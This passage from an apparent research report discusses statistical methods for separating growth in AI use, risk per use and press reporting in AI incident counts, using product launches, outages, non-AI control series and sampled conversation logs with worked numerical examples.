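A sudden change in use can isolate the effect of N if risk per use and reporting stay the same. Suppose a company releases an image generator in one country in March and in a similar country in September. Between those dates, both countries are exposed to the same world news and covered by the same database editors, but only the first has the product. Faster growth in fake-image incidents in the first country would be evidence of the product's effect.

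However, a launch attracts local journalists and inexperienced users, so p and λ may rise along with N. The company also chooses the order of launches. If it starts where demand is strongest, incidents might have grown faster there even without the launch.

Outages are less open to this objection because nobody chooses their timing, but most are too short to cause a detectable drop in the AIID's incident counts. Suppose an outage halves the use that leads to incidents, and incidents are proportional to use. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, an analyst needs a period in which about 26 incidents would normally occur. At the AIID's 2025 rate of about one a day, the outage would have to last nearly four weeks. At AIM's average of 326 incidents a month, it would have to last two or three days.

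ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for most of April 2023 after the data protection authority intervened, and that interruption is about the right length. But the AIID recorded only 149 incidents worldwide that year, or about 11 every four weeks, and few of them would be from Italy.

Combining several outages is more promising. The CLTR researchers who search X for AI misbehaviour found about ten incidents a day in March 2026. If one developer's agents caused 40% of these and were offline for ten full days over a year, the expected count for those days would fall from 100 to 60. Chance variation has a standard deviation of 10, so the drop would be easy to see. The drop would be smaller if users switched to a rival's agents. The analyst would need daily usage figures for each product and the date each incident happened.

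A permanent withdrawal gives a longer period to study. Cruise's suspension showed up in California's mandatory collision record but not in the AIID, so the design works much better with records that do not depend on press coverage. If a company withdraws a product after an unusually bad month, incidents would probably have fallen somewhat the next month even without the withdrawal.

### Incidents that do not involve AI

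Placebo covariates replace the supposed cause with something that cannot affect AI incidents. An analyst can also replace the outcome by counting technology failures that are unrelated to AI but appear in the same newspapers. More thorough technology journalism should raise both counts, while more AI compute should affect only the count of AI incidents.

Failures of banks' computer systems might serve as a control for changes in press coverage. Suppose, hypothetically, that banks notify a regulator of 400 failures in each of two years, and that the press covers 50 in the first year and 60 in the second. Coverage has risen from 12.5% to 15% of failures, or by a factor of 1.2. If reported AI incidents doubled over the same period and their coverage improved equally, changes in use and risk per use would account for the remaining growth, a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.67. The method requires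 the regulator's record because, without it, nobody could tell whether the press had covered a larger share of failures or there had been more of them.

This isolates only the part of p that AI incidents share with other technology news. Editors may have moved reporters from banking to AI. If coverage of bank failures fell by 20% while coverage of AI incidents rose by 25%, the method would attribute growth by a factor of 2 / 0.8, or 2.5, to use and risk. The right factor would be 2 / 1.25, or 1.6, which is closer to the uncorrected 2 than to 2.5.

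The control is safer to use as a warning that the correlation may be spurious. If regressing bank failures on AI compute gives about the same elasticity as regressing AI incidents on it, both regressions have probably picked up a common trend. This test works only if AI does not affect the controls, which is becoming less likely as banks and hackers adopt it.

The main missing dataset is a count of non-AI technology failures collected the same way as the AI incidents. The OECD is well placed to produce one because AIM already sorts the news automatically. It could apply similar rules to technology failures that don't involve AI and publish the two series together.

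### Incident rates from random samples of logs

Developers can measure λ without relying on journalists by drawing a random sample of conversations or agent tasks and judging each by fixed criteria. A larger sample makes the estimated rate more precise but does not systematically raise it, whereas searching harder for known kinds of trouble does.

Suppose reviewers find 30 harmful outputs in 100,000 conversations with one model version and 18 in 100,000 with the next. The observed rate fell by 40%, but the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.33 to 1.08, so the underlying rate could have stayed the same. With four times as many conversations and the same observed rates, the interval would be 0.45 to 0.80.

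Samples this large require an automated judge, and even a small error rate can badly distort the comparison. If the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones, it will flag 12.7 conversations per 10,000 for the first version and 11.6 for the second. Most of these are false alarms, and they make a 40% fall in harmful outputs look like a fall of 8.5%. People therefore have to check what the judge flags. They should also apply the same criteria to saved samples from both versions, because a stricter judge could make a safer model look worse.

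New versions may also attract different users and tasks. If the second version handles more medical questions, its average rate could rise even if it answers every kind of question more safely. The developer can compare rates within each kind of task, then average them using the same mix of tasks for both versions. Assigning versions to users at random would be better.

OpenAI published something close to this comparison in October 2025. It estimated that in recent ChatGPT traffic, an update to GPT-5 had cut by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of the company's standards in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians who reviewed responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The comparison covers one kind of conversation and uses the company's own criteria, so it cannot be used to estimate λ across all AI use. OpenAI also estimated that about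 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but this measures how many users were in distress rather than how often ChatGPT harmed them.

Companies' moderation totals are no substitute for sampled rates. When OpenAI dropped a feature that let search engines find shared chats, the automatic removal of links made up over 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative in 2024. Trout and colleagues had to exclude these removals so that one product decision would not dominate the year's total.

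To use this design for attribution, outsiders would need the same measurement from several developers over several years, along with the sampling method, criteria and error rates. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, which would also help analysts re-examine older models. Open-source tools that people run on their own computers leave no central log, so many deepfakes would still be missing from the data. Logs also seldom show whether anyone was harmed. Following up with a smaller sample of users could help estimate the harm, though people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't.

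If developers published such rates along with total use, analysts could calculate the reporting probability as p = R / (N × λ). In this invented example, reported incidents rise 2.5-fold:

| | Conversations (N) | Incidents per million (λ) | Incidents that happened | Reported (R) | Reporting probability (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 billion | 3 | 6,000 | 60 | 1.0% |
| Second year | 5 billion | 2 | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |

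Use grew 2.5-fold, risk per use fell by a third, and the share of incidents that were reported rose by half. The last two changes cancel out, so reported incidents also grew 2.5-fold, although actual incidents grew only 1.67-fold.
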